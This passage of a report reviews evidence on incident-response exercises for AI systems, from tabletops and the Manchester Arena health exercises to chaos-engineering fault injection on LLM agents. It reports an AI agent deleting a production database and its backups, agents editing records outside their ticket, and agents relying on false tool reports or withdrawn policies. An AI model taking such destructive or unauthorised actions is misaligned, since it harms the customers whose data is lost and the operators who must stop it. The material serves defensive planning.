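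The government's longer-term aim is to fold AI into existing incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, quotes the White House's AI Action Plan as calling for AI incident response to be part of existing doctrine and best practice in both the public and private sectors. If that happens, AI scenarios should appear in ordinary cybersecurity tabletops, and fewer organisations will need a separate AI exercise.

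### A role-play with no attacker

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, uses a much shorter format. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that detects deepfakes (faked videos and recordings). Officials have been relying on the tool to judge whether a video is real, and the answer has grave geopolitical consequences.

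In this scenario, the tool is still running and no one has broken in, but its answer about the video may be wrong. Officials can easily switch it off, but they still have to decide what to believe and whether to tell anyone who has already acted on the result. A playbook that begins with "revoke the credential" might not help a team make these decisions.

In-Q-Tel's choice of such cases is consistent with its 2021 analysis with BNH.AI, which found that 95% of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. That figure is a poor guide to the present, because it predates current agents and the attacks on them, and journalists may never hear of successful attacks. Still, if a similar proportion holds, an organisation that rehearses only attacks is preparing for a minority of its incidents. Both of CISA's exercises were about cybersecurity.

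Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because it can take weeks to find out why a complicated system failed, and somebody has to decide what to do with it in the meantime. This is a good subject for a one-hour tabletop. The facilitator tells the group that the support agent will stay offline for three weeks and asks each department how it would cope. Staff can probably handle the tickets by hand for a day, but by the second week the support lead may be asking for overtime money and permission to let some complaints wait. It is better to find out before an incident who can grant those requests.

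One of Brennen's nine topics for an incident response policy is whether to watch a suspicious system or intervene, a question technical playbooks often skip. Watching may reveal what an attacker wants, but it gives them more time to do damage. People can argue about that trade-off properly only when no one is losing data, so it also suits a tabletop discussion.

The slides don't include any results from the role-plays, so it is hard to say how often participants change anything afterwards.

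### Planning for the day after

AI companies hold exercises of their own. In the October Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack large enough to cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

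The planning covers worst cases, but most of it concerns politics. The companies expect a public revolt and a rush to legislate, and are mainly working to educate members of Congress beforehand. According to Curi, executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to influence the proposals that leaders will pick up after a disaster.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company runs "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic, which has promised in its safety framework to run exercises to test its readiness, declined to comment.

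OpenAI's comment describes a tabletop exercise, but doesn't mention whether its engineers also practise cutting off a model or how long that takes. They may well do so, and a political reporter's sources would be more likely to know about the political side. Planning for the aftermath is also legitimate, since a company has to deal with legislators during a disaster. But this report that AI companies are preparing for a catastrophe doesn't show that they have rehearsed stopping one.

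Deployers could adapt the idea to rehearse suddenly losing a model they depend on. Some members of Congress want to pause advanced AI development, and a proposal to require a kill switch on advanced systems has bipartisan support, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. A bank might ask its staff what they would do if the model behind its fraud checks became unavailable at nine on a Monday morning, with no word on when it would return. The outage would not be the bank's fault, and its own kill switch would not help.

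### How a tabletop can pass a bad plan

In a tabletop, an engineer says "I'd revoke the credential", and about five seconds later the facilitator moves on. If the step actually takes 25 minutes rather than the ten in the playbook, participants won't find out. Facilitators also have to compress time to fit a night's events into an afternoon. The example above fits almost seven hours into 75 minutes, and most of what it leaves out is the waiting, searching and redoing that tend to slow real responses.

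The information participants receive is also too clean. Every inject is true, relevant and written in complete sentences, and participants already know from the invitation that there is an AI incident. In a real incident, the first sign might be three odd complaints among 400 ordinary ones, and an hour could pass before anybody connects them. Meanwhile, the engineer may be investigating a sensible theory about a faulty database.

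Discussion-based tabletops don't test tools or permissions, so participants won't discover that the emergency account's password has expired or that the log they need is kept for only seven days. SANS, a company that trains security staff, describes a real incident in which the defenders had not checked their fallback, an AI model they could run on their own machines, for hidden behaviour. In almost any tabletop, "We would switch to the backup model" would have passed as a good answer, even though nobody knew whether the backup was safe.

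Tabletops are also likely to have better attendance than a real incident at night. The commander, the lawyer and the best AI engineer are all in the room because the organiser chose a date that suited them. If a response needs six people and each independently has an 80% chance of answering the phone at night, all six will answer only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

Finally, the results depend on the facilitator's choice of scenario. Most facilitators want one that the group can finish in the time available and that won't offend their employer. If they also wrote the playbook, they will naturally pick an incident it covers, so the playbook does well and its gaps stay hidden. For example, a team that rehearses its response to an attacker won't discover that it has no procedure for a biased tool.

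In *From Tabletop to Reality*, a SANS article about ordinary cyber crises, Datta lists ten gaps that exercises for executives repeatedly expose. The first is that organisations struggle to carry out their written plans because these lack a clear sequence or an owner for each step. Most organisations also name a backup communication channel, but few have tested it under realistic conditions. Organisations also underestimate how long recovery takes. Datta concludes that they should use exercises to find weaknesses, not as proof of readiness. Datta doesn't say how many exercises the list is based on, and SANS sells such exercises, so it has an incentive to report that they expose gaps.

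Datta's list is at least evidence that rehearsals for executives find some flaws. Discussion can reveal a missing owner or an unclear threshold for declaring a crisis, but people discover that a chat platform is unreachable only when they try to log in.

This makes a failed tabletop far more informative than a successful one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a team thinks its plan has a 50% chance of working. A sound plan passes a tabletop 95% of the time, and a flawed one passes 70% of the time, because most of its flaws lie in execution. After a pass, the chance that the plan is sound is

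0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 58%.

After a failure, the team's confidence in the plan falls to about 14%, and the plan almost certainly needs work. If six calm people with the playbook in front of them can't agree on who may stop the agent, they won't do better half asleep during a real incident. A pass raises confidence by only eight points, so it is a less useful result to report to the board.

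### What talking does well

Tabletops are still worth running because they take little time and don't interrupt service to customers. A two-hour session with ten people takes 20 hours of work, plus perhaps a day or two of preparation. CISA's June exercise took more than 200 hours of participants' time, not counting travel, which is still modest for a meeting of that many agencies and companies.

Tabletops also bring in people who would never attend a technical drill. A lawyer has little to do while an engineer revokes a credential, and most executives won't sit through it. FedScoop quotes Clayton Romans, then an associate director at CISA, as saying that the June exercise aimed to give new and experienced companies a common vocabulary. Specialists disagree about what counts as an incident and even about what "containment" means. It is much better to learn in an exercise than during a leak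 that a supplier uses the word differently.

Some parts of an incident response consist mainly of talking. When a company decides whether to notify a regulator or pay for three weeks of overtime, several people discuss it and one of them decides. A tabletop reproduces this fairly well, although participants are better rested and under less pressure than in a real incident. It is therefore reasonable evidence about who decides and on what grounds. But it reproduces technical tasks such as revoking a credential very badly, so it is poor evidence about how those would go.

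Some events are too dangerous to stage. No regulator will allow a bank to corrupt real accounts for practice, and nobody should cut off a city's water to test whether the AI companies and the utility can contact each other. For loss-of-control plans that involve shutting down networks or power, a discussion among the people who would give the order may be the only full rehearsal, though parts of it, such as the phone calls, can still be real.

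### Making a tabletop harder to pass

Most of the weaknesses are fairly easy to fix, and the simplest fix is a no-notice call. A few days before the session, the organiser rings the on-call number at an inconvenient hour, says that the call is an exercise, and records how long it takes to reach someone authorised to stop the agent. The tabletop can then use the measured time, say 35 minutes, instead of an assumed one. Staff will resent frequent calls at 3 a.m., so two or three a year is probably enough, with time off the next morning.

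A facilitator can make up for perfect attendance by removing people during the exercise. For example, ten minutes in, the incident commander turns over a card saying they are on a plane, and must watch in silence while the deputy takes over. This works best with the person everybody relies on, who on an AI team is often the one engineer who understands the agent. If the group can't continue without that engineer, the company has learned that its incident response depends on one person.

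Live lookups probably improve a tabletop most. Whenever someone says "I'd check the log" or "I'd ring the supplier", they have to open the log or find the number while the clock runs. They change nothing on the live system, so the risk is small. In the support agent's case, participants could look up:

- how many credentials the agent has, and who created each one
- which exact version of the model is answering customers
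- the oldest log entry they can still read
- whether the emergency administrator account lets them in
- the developer's security contact, and when anyone last used it

This slows the session, so the team will get through fewer injects, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile. In the invented example, suppose live lookups catch enough flaws that a bad plan passes only 40% of the time instead of 70%. A pass would then raise the team's confidence in the plan from 50% to about 70%, instead of 58%. The team still wouldn't know whether revoking the credential stops the agent, because nobody has revoked it.

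Facilitators can also make the information messier. One inject could be wrong, another could arrive twice with different numbers, and an early one could offer a plausible false lead, such as a model update released the evening before. Running one stretch in real time is also useful. If the playbook says that a holding statement goes out within 30 minutes, the communications officer should have 30 minutes to write it, get the lawyer's approval and show it to the room. Many groups will find that the approval takes longer than the writing.

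Someone other than the playbook's author should choose the scenario, preferably basing it on an incident at another company, such as the PocketOS deletion. In that exercise, the facilitator announces that the agent deleted the production database and its backups nine seconds ago, then asks what the playbook's first step is. For many teams it will be some form of containment, which would come too late because the deletion is already complete.

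## Studies that measured what exercises change

A team can discuss the PocketOS deletion, agree that the session was useful, and respond no better when one of its own agents goes wrong. Testing whether an exercise helps means measuring what participants know or do afterwards, preferably against similar people who didn't take part. Nobody seems to have done this with teams that respond to AI incidents. Researchers in emergency medicine and public health have tried hardest, and cybersecurity researchers have done a little work, mostly with students.

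### Four levels of effect

Researchers who study training often sort their findings into the four levels of a model that Donald Kirkpatrick first published in 1959. *Reaction* is how satisfied participants were with the exercise. *Learning* is the knowledge or skill they gained. *Behaviour* is what they do differently in their work because of it, and *results* are the effects on the organisation and the people it serves.

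If on-call engineers rate a tabletop about the AI support agent that edits the wrong customer records four out of five, that is a reaction. If they can now name every credential the agent holds, they have learned something. If one of them disables those credentials within ten minutes in the next real incident, the exercise may have changed behaviour, and if fewer customers end up with wrong addresses, it may have changed results. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, since an engineer who knows every credential may still be unable to disable them because their own password has expired.

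*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of tabletops on disaster response before patients reach hospital, selected from 2,441 screened records. An earlier review, *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* (de Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues, 2020), covered 62 evaluations of courses, training and exercises.

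| Level | Example for an AI team | Mass-casualty tabletops (13 studies) | Infectious disease training and exercises (62 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Engineers rate the session as useful | 10 | 45 |
| Learning | Engineers can name the agent's credentials | 10 | 45 |
| Behaviour | An engineer disables them in time in a real incident | 2 | 9 |
| Results | Fewer customers have wrong records | 3 | 4 |

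Prashanth and colleagues also put eight studies in an extra category between learning and behaviour, for performance during the exercise, such as how accurately paramedics sorted simulated casualties. This seems sensible. How quickly an engineer responds in a drill is better evidence than a quiz score, but weaker evidence than their response to a real incident, because they know it is a drill.

The evidence in the last two rows of the table is weaker than it looks. De Rooij and colleagues accepted self-reports of changed behaviour, and their fourth level includes organisational changes such as new procedures, whether or not anyone benefited. In the newer review, a Swedish course counts at the results level partly because its organisers later held refresher meetings and revised contingency plans. Of the 13 studies, only the one by Skryabina and colleagues followed people through to a real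 emergency.

This gap in the evidence is understandable, because disasters are rare, and when one happens it is hard to trace anything that went well to one training day. Prashanth and colleagues argue that the missing evidence reflects a lack of follow-up, not a failure of the exercises. That's fair, but a manager who asks for proof that tabletops improve real responses will mostly get satisfaction scores and test results.

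### Finding gaps and closing them

The evidence that tabletops find problems is better. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes 31 tabletops held with American state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006, on outbreaks of smallpox, pandemic flu and other diseases. Nearly all the departments had trouble deciding when to set up a formal command structure and who would be incident commander. People were often unsure who should take laboratory samples to be tested, and in a few places the police were surprised to learn that it was their job. Modest questioning exposed serious gaps in plans for extra hospital capacity. One participant had tents and beds ready but said "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them". It probably helped that the facilitators came from outside the departments and had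 no reason to protect the plans.

It is harder to say whether the departments then improved. Dausey and colleagues noticed that the later exercises went much better than the earlier ones. But they didn't exercise any department twice, so the departments that did well in 2006 can't have learned from an earlier session in the series. Federal money, new guidance and other preparation are more likely explanations. A department that had held its own tabletop every year would have seen much the same improvement and might well have credited the tabletops.

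### Trials that compare kinds of training

A controlled trial can separate the effect of an exercise from other influences. Prashanth and colleagues found only one that assigned people at random, in which Chumvanichaya and colleagues in Thailand compared virtual reality with traditional teaching of triage (deciding which casualties need treatment first) among 83 paramedic students. Even a clear result in favor of one method would show only how best to teach an individual skill, not whether talking through a disaster prepares a team to handle one.

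A more relevant study, by Alakrawi and colleagues in Saudi Arabia, evaluated full-scale and tabletop exercises with 45 senior paramedic students, using a road accident scenario with 15 patients. The researchers did not assign students at random (a quasi-experimental design), so any groups they compared could have differed from the start. The study was also small. If 45 students were split into two roughly equal groups, a trial would reliably detect only a large difference, around 0.8 standard deviations, which is enough to lift an average student above about 80% of the other group.

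Prashanth and colleagues mapped these studies without ranking the types of exercise by effectiveness or formally appraising the studies' quality, so their review can't establish whether live practice works better than discussion. It provides even less evidence on how long the benefits last, because only the Thai trial retested people after a delay, and that was just one week.

Skryabina and colleagues conclude that the best frequency and type of exercise "remain to be determined", so any recommended frequency, including CoSAI's quarterly tabletops, is partly guesswork. The English health service requires hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop every year, and a major live exercise every three years.

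### Two exercises before the Manchester Arena bombing

In the Manchester study, 108 health staff, mostly commanders, spent 22 March 2017 on a tabletop called Exercise Elsa. They talked through two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties, using a new plan for distributing patients among the region's hospitals. A week later, an operations-based exercise called Exercise Socrates tested the same plan with a scenario of a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. Ambulance staff distributed 187 simulated casualties in real time, and hospitals had to decide how to treat the ones they received.

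On 22 May a suicide bomber attacked a concert at Manchester Arena. The bomb killed 22 people and physically injured 237, according to the police estimate in the Manchester Arena Inquiry report (2022). That night the health service used the new distribution plan, which was still being refined.

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed staff who had responded to that attack or to two attacks in London the same year. They received 86 replies, 79 of them from Manchester, and interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders by telephone. Thirty-six of the 86 had attended a recent exercise and 50 had not.

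The two groups gave similar answers to most questions. Of those who had attended an exercise, 92% were clear about their main role, compared with 90% of those who hadn't. The two groups also rated their own performance about equally, and 79% of each said they had followed the major incident plan. The only clear difference among 18 such comparisons was in how they rated their own training. Those who had attended an exercise gave it an average score of 3.61, against 3.06 for the others (*p* = 0.001). This difference is probably not due to chance, since if exercises made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing a result this strong somewhere among 18 independent comparisons.

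In the survey, 24 of the 28 people who had been to the live exercise (86%) said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who had been to the tabletop (38%). Eight people had been to both, so the two groups overlap.

| Exercises attended | People | Said the tabletop helped | Said the live exercise helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop only | 5 | 2 | Did not attend |
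| Both | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Live exercise only | 20 | Did not attend | 19 |

Only the eight people in the middle row attended both exercises, and among them the live exercise led by five to three. Most of the gap comes from the 20 who attended only the live exercise, nearly all of whom found it useful. They may well have had different jobs from the people at the tabletop. The tabletop was mainly for commanders, while the live exercise gave hospital staff practice at the tasks they would carry out on the night. Commanders may have got less from either kind of exercise.

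The interviews are more persuasive than the percentages because people described specific actions. One clinician kept operating theatre space free for head injuries and was certain the decision came from the exercise. Hospital staff set up a one-way flow of patients and treated injured parents alongside their children. An exercise had revealed a problem with blood supply, which the team solved before the attack. Another interviewee said nobody would have chosen to use the unfinished distribution plan without the confidence they had gained from Exercise Socrates.

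One staff member panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found an action card (a short list of one role's duties) and worked through it. They weren't sure it would have gone as well six months after the training.

### How strong the Manchester evidence is

The study by Skryabina and colleagues provides evidence that the exercises improved the response. They call it "strong objective evidence", but it seems neither strong nor objective.

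Almost everything they measured is people's own opinion. For an objective measure, they might have compared how long patients waited for a scan or an operation when treated by teams with and without recent practice. People who have spent a day on an exercise tend to think it was worthwhile, especially when asked about it in a survey. Health organisations passed the survey link on to their staff, and those who felt strongly about exercises may have been more likely to answer. Three of the five authors worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England when the exercises took place. The agency helped to run the exercises, but none of the three was on the delivery teams.

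The study is also much weaker evidence about tabletops than about live exercises. In the group of 36, only five people had attended the tabletop alone, and three had been to a different exercise in London. Only one of the 21 interviewees had attended just the tabletop. Prashanth and colleagues still include the study in their review of tabletops, but they list the live exercise's scenario for it. They also give it 125 participants, while the paper has 86 survey responses. Without this study, their review would have only one study of behaviour, the Swedish course, and no evidence from a real emergency.

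Some of these weaknesses could hide a real benefit. People who had missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who had attended, and some said they were glad to have them. If the trained staff helped everyone, comparing the two groups would understate the effect. And when 90% of people are already clear about their role, there is little room for improvement. Self-rated performance differed by 0.12 points on average, but with so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.2 points worse to almost 0.5 points better.

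Recent, realistic practice probably helped the hospitals respond. The best evidence is the decision to use the new plan, which was a specific choice with a plausible link to the exercise. How much the tabletop contributed is very uncertain.

### What nobody fixed after Winchester Accord

The police and fire services had also rehearsed, with a much worse outcome. In May 2016 they took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre. The police Force Duty Officer, the inspector who leads the first response to an attack, could not keep up, especially early on. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. A fire service manager later told the public inquiry that the fire and ambulance services had been expecting a call from the duty officer or a firearms commander, according to Counter Terror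 Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*.

The police had another warning six months before the bombing, when inspectors told the force that it relied too heavily on the duty officer (Ng, 2021, *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*). An exercise in July, called Sherman, had also simulated an attack in the same room where the bomber struck ten months later.

On the night of the bombing, the duty officer was again struggling within 26 minutes, and people had trouble reaching him by phone, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. The officer told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but its chair, Sir John Saunders, found that he "simply had too much to do". A lawyer for the bereaved families said firefighters took more than two hours to arrive.

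Saunders called Winchester Accord a "significant missed opportunity", The Independent reports. Greater Manchester Police accepted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the duty officer's burden. The inquiry also found that some emergency services had no system for ensuring staff learned from exercises, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

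Hindsight can't fully explain why this warning stands out, because the inspectors raised the same problem separately before the attack. But it may have been harder to pick out at the time, since a police force can come out of a single exercise with dozens of recommendations and no obvious way to tell which will turn out to be vital.

Winchester Accord was a realistic exercise that found the right problem a year before the bombing. In Kirkpatrick's terms, people learned something but the organisation didn't change its behaviour, a failure unrelated to the usual limits of tabletops. Staff at the hospitals had only two months between their exercises and the bombing, but they fixed several problems in that time.

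The hospitals' changes may have been easier to make. Skryabina and colleagues found that staff mostly changed things within their own control, and found less evidence that they had questioned the assumptions and policies behind them. An operating theatre team can decide by itself to hold a room for head injuries, but relieving the duty officer meant moving work to other people and agreeing with the fire and ambulance services how they would find out about an attack.

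### Cybersecurity tabletops

Cybersecurity is the closest field to AI incident response, and it has even less evidence of this kind. In *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) found 140 papers that might concern tabletops in computing and chose 14 to review in detail. Only three of the 14 dealt with assessing the people involved. One studied mistakes by facilitators, and another relied on observers' unstructured impressions. In the third, observers scored each response on whether it was timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective.

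Six of the 14 papers evaluated the exercise, but none reported using a specific research method. Organisers mostly asked participants what they thought. Vykopal and colleagues partly attribute this to the work of preparing exercises by hand, which leaves instructors little time to assess anyone. Researchers in the field were not systematically collecting data on whether participants learned anything.

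In July 2026, much the same team published a follow-up, *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026), which describes 25 exercises on a web platform called INJECT. The platform delivers the injects and logs what each team does, including its emails, its use of simulated tools such as a firewall, and the time it takes to reach each milestone. If the scenario involves stolen personal data, an instructor can see which teams thought to tell the regulator and how long they took.

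This solves much of the data-collection problem, but the paper doesn't use the data to show that anyone improved. It reports no control group and no before-and-after test. Its 24 lessons come from questionnaires and from focus groups with eight instructors, who thought that students were more engaged and worked together better. This is mainly evidence of how people reacted to the exercises. The paper counts 743 participants, but 444 of those come from four exercises in the same university course, each with about 110 students over two years. The same students probably took all four, which would make the number of different people nearer 400.

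The logs could support a stronger study. Many students took several exercises, so the researchers could compare students' performance on their first and fourth exercises, as long as they varied the order of the scenarios. Otherwise, better performance on an easy final scenario could be mistaken for learning.

Some of the practical lessons are still useful. Teams of three worked best, because some people in larger groups stopped contributing. Designers who didn't investigate what trainees needed tended to build scenarios around their own interests. Students kept asking for more time to discuss their decisions afterwards, and Vykopal and colleagues came to think most of the learning happens in that discussion. An organisation that has to shorten a tabletop should probably drop an inject and keep the full debrief.

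### What should carry over to AI teams

The lesson from Winchester Accord should apply to AI teams almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on anything medical. A team that finds a gap needs to close it and then retest that part of the response. Fixes that need another department or a supplier deserve the most attention, because they are the most likely to stall.

The incident commander can be overloaded in much the same way as the duty officer, because the commander has to make the main decisions while everyone else calls for news. If ten people call in the first half hour and each call takes four minutes, the calls alone would take 40 minutes. During an exercise, an observer can count the calls and decisions each person has to handle. Having a deputy answer the phone may be enough to fix the problem.

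Recent practice probably matters for AI teams too. Hospital staff worried about forgetting what they had practised, but even an AI team that remembers its practice may find it out of date, because someone has since given the agent a new tool or moved it to another model. It would make sense to repeat the relevant part of an exercise after such a change, as well as on fixed dates.

The benefits that Manchester's staff described may not carry over as well to AI teams. Surgeons and nurses treat injured people every day, so the exercises mainly had to teach them to coordinate and to handle a large number of patients. Many AI engineers have never revoked an agent's credential in an emergency, and an afternoon's discussion won't give them that skill.

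On the other hand, discussing roles in a tabletop could make a more visible difference for AI teams. Manchester's staff were mostly clear about their roles with or without an exercise, whereas ISACA's poll suggests that many organisations are unsure who is accountable for their AI systems.

The triage studies apply least to AI incidents. They test individual students on problems with an agreed right answer, whereas an AI team often has to act before anyone knows what kind of incident it has.

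AI companies could run a better trial than most hospitals can, because they can stage a harmless version of the incident and use logs to time the response. A company could randomly assign half of its on-call engineers to a tabletop and half to hands-on practice, then give each engineer an unannounced test with a dummy agent three months later. If the true rates of stopping the agent within ten minutes were 60% in one group and 80% in the other, the trial would need about 80 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 50% and 90%, about 20 in each would be enough. Few companies have 160 engineers on call for AI systems, so several would probably have to run the same test and pool their results.

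## Live drills and chaos engineering on AI systems

For about twenty years, software companies have deliberately broken parts of their own systems to see whether the service survives and whether staff can repair it. They developed these methods for websites and data centres, and most of the evidence comes from those settings. The methods are still the closest thing to a practical test of an AI playbook. For example, a team has to revoke an agent's credential to find out whether doing so stops the agent.

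### How a chaos experiment works

Chaos engineering starts with a number that shows whether the service is working for its users. Engineers at Netflix count how many people successfully start a video each second, as Basiri, Behnam and colleagues explain in *Chaos Engineering* (2017). The count follows much the same pattern every day, so a sudden dip means trouble. Processor load would be a worse choice because it can jump without affecting viewers. For the support agent that edits customer records, one good number is how many changes it makes outside its current ticket, which should stay at zero. Another is the share of tickets it closes correctly within an hour.

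The engineers then write down a prediction that this number will hold despite a particular fault. Netflix has a service that records where each viewer stopped watching, and people should still be able to start a video if that service fails. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix's software would test this. The software picks 1% of users at random, makes the service fail for them, and compares them with another random 1% for whom everything works. Without the second group, engineers could mistake a dip during a big football match for an effect of the fault.

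Engineers have to limit the possible damage before they introduce a fault. Netflix runs these experiments only from nine to five on weekdays, when engineers are at work to fix whatever breaks, and together the experiments may affect at most 5% of a region's traffic. The software automatically stops an experiment if too many people in the test group can't watch videos.

That stop signal has to be fast. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was about five minutes old, so the engineers set up a separate feed that reports every second. The support agent has a similar problem, because its playbook calls for comparing changes with tickets only every ten minutes. At 40 changes a minute, an experiment on real records could damage 400 of them before the first signal to stop.

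Finally, the engineers compare the two groups. If the prediction failed, they repair the weakness and run the experiment again. If it held, they can be a little more confident, but only until the system changes. This is why Netflix automates its experiments and repeats them.

### What Netflix and Google uncovered

Netflix's first well-known chaos engineering tool was Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours. Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a server. In a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, Netflix simulates the loss of a whole region of Amazon's cloud. It can't switch the region off, so it redirects that region's viewers to other regions.

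The later, automated experiments found timeouts that engineers had set wrongly, and services that mattered more to the business than their owners had thought. In one experiment, engineers made a service return errors and the rest of the system coped, which gave false reassurance. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them, a kind of failure the experiment hadn't covered.

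Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) began in 2006 with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It grew into an annual event lasting several days, in which the organisers break live systems and bar key experts and managers from helping. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes a simulated earthquake that cut off the company's headquarters in California. Some teams had moved their services from the lost data centre to their own workstations, which were now cut off as well. Staff in other offices needed to take over the alerts, but the setting that redirected them depended on a system that was down. An approvals system switched over successfully, but nothing could be approved because all the approvers were at headquarters.

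The drills also exposed problems with the written procedures. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line held only 40. Staff at a data centre running on generators had to buy diesel but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they accepted an employee's offer to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

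A tabletop might well have caught the absent approvers, but it would probably have missed the 40-caller limit because participants are already in the room and don't need to call in.

These are insiders' accounts, and neither company compared its outages with those of a similar company that ran no drills, so they are weak evidence about how much drills reduce outages. They are much better evidence that drills find faults, because a fault such as a full phone line can be observed directly, without a control group.

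### Six faults for an AI system

The same method works for an AI system, although some of the faults are new. The table applies the method to the support agent, with example figures.

| Fault | How to cause it | Prediction | Signal to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails or slows down | Block or delay the model's replies for 1% of tickets | Each of those tickets reaches a member of staff within 5 minutes | An urgent ticket has waited 10 minutes |
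| A tool returns wrong data | Report success for a change that the tool did not make | The agent rereads the record before confirming the change | A false confirmation is about to go to a real customer |
| The memory or index is corrupt | Plant a harmless false note in a copy of the memory | Staff find and remove the note within an hour | The note turns up outside the copy |
| Someone revokes a credential | Disable a test agent's credential while it edits dummy records | The records system accepts no change after 10 minutes | The test agent touches a real record |
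| The team has to roll back | Order a return to the previous release in a copy of the system | The standing test cases pass within an hour | The copy sends anything to the live system |
| The on-call person does not answer | Ask the engineer privately to ignore one page | The deputy acknowledges within 5 minutes | Nobody has answered after 10 minutes |

The unanswered page is a good first drill because it puts no customers at risk and needs no software. The false report of success needs the most care because it may mislead customers as well as the agent.

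### What injected faults do to agents

As recently as May 2025, chaos engineering for language-model agents was mostly a plan. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposed it for systems of several models working together, where an agent might crash, hallucinate or stop communicating with the others. The paper outlined a doctoral project and had no experimental results on such systems. Researchers have since published several experiments, mostly on single agents and their tools.

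In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools that could delay a reply, drop it, corrupt it or replace it with an error message. They based the mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 open-source projects. They ran two open-weight models, one six times the size of the other, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, for 1,350 runs in all. The faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater a share of its score than the smaller one.

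Yet the agents finished 88% to 97% of the runs that included faults, depending on the model and framework. A dashboard that counted finished tasks would have shown little wrong while the answers got much worse. Scoring the answers can also miss problems. In one run, the agent did unit conversions from memory without calling the tool, and the grading model gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A team running its own experiment should therefore choose a measure that checks the records themselves.

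The 60% drop is not a forecast for any particular company. Bug reports over-represent persistent faults, so 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and retrying doesn't help with those. Both models are also weaker than today's best. Agents do better with temporary faults. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a simple type of agent recovered from 38 of 47 injected faults, and a more elaborate type that reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. That difference could easily be chance, and the models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

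Errors that look like success are more worrying. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models as shop and airline assistants. One of the faults it introduced made the booking tool report success while leaving the reservation unchanged. The agents relied on this false report in 101 of the 141 runs in the main set with this fault. In 57 of those runs they never saw evidence against the report, in 27 they saw it too late, and in 17 they relied on the report even though they had seen the unchanged booking.

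GPT-5.6 Luna read the real booking before relying on it in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30. Removing a cue to reread the booking raised the number of runs that relied on the false report from 76 of 115 to all 115. A company that rewrites its prompt should therefore repeat this test or, better, have ordinary code reread the record after every change.

When an agent gets no reply, it can't tell whether a refund has gone through or needs sending again. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed stored model outputs through a test system while injecting ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost replies and repeated requests. In 200 trials with crashes or repeats, each of the three simpler designs repeated an action in 117 of them. The full design, in which the target system recognised each action by a fixed identifier, repeated no actions.

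Preventing duplicates didn't show whether an action had gone through, though. When Xu switched off the step that checks the target system after a crash, all 100 actions that had gone through just before a crash were left in doubt. The full design resolved them all, but it handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest design. It also required a saved record before marking an action complete, so when Xu made the record-keeping fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A playbook for refunds needs a person to settle such unresolved actions.

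A bad memory can still affect agents after it has been removed. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines agents that still retrieve a policy after someone has withdrawn it. When the first agent acted on the withdrawn policy and wrote its decision in a journal, a second agent repeated the dangerous action in 42 of 62 runs. It still did so in 13 runs when withdrawn records were filtered out before it read anything, presumably because the journal still contained the decision. Staff in a memory drill should therefore have to find both the planted memory and any notes that agents wrote because of it.

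All these experiments tested software and none timed an on-call team, so they are useful for choosing which faults to rehearse but can't show how quickly people would respond.

### Shutdown and rollback drills

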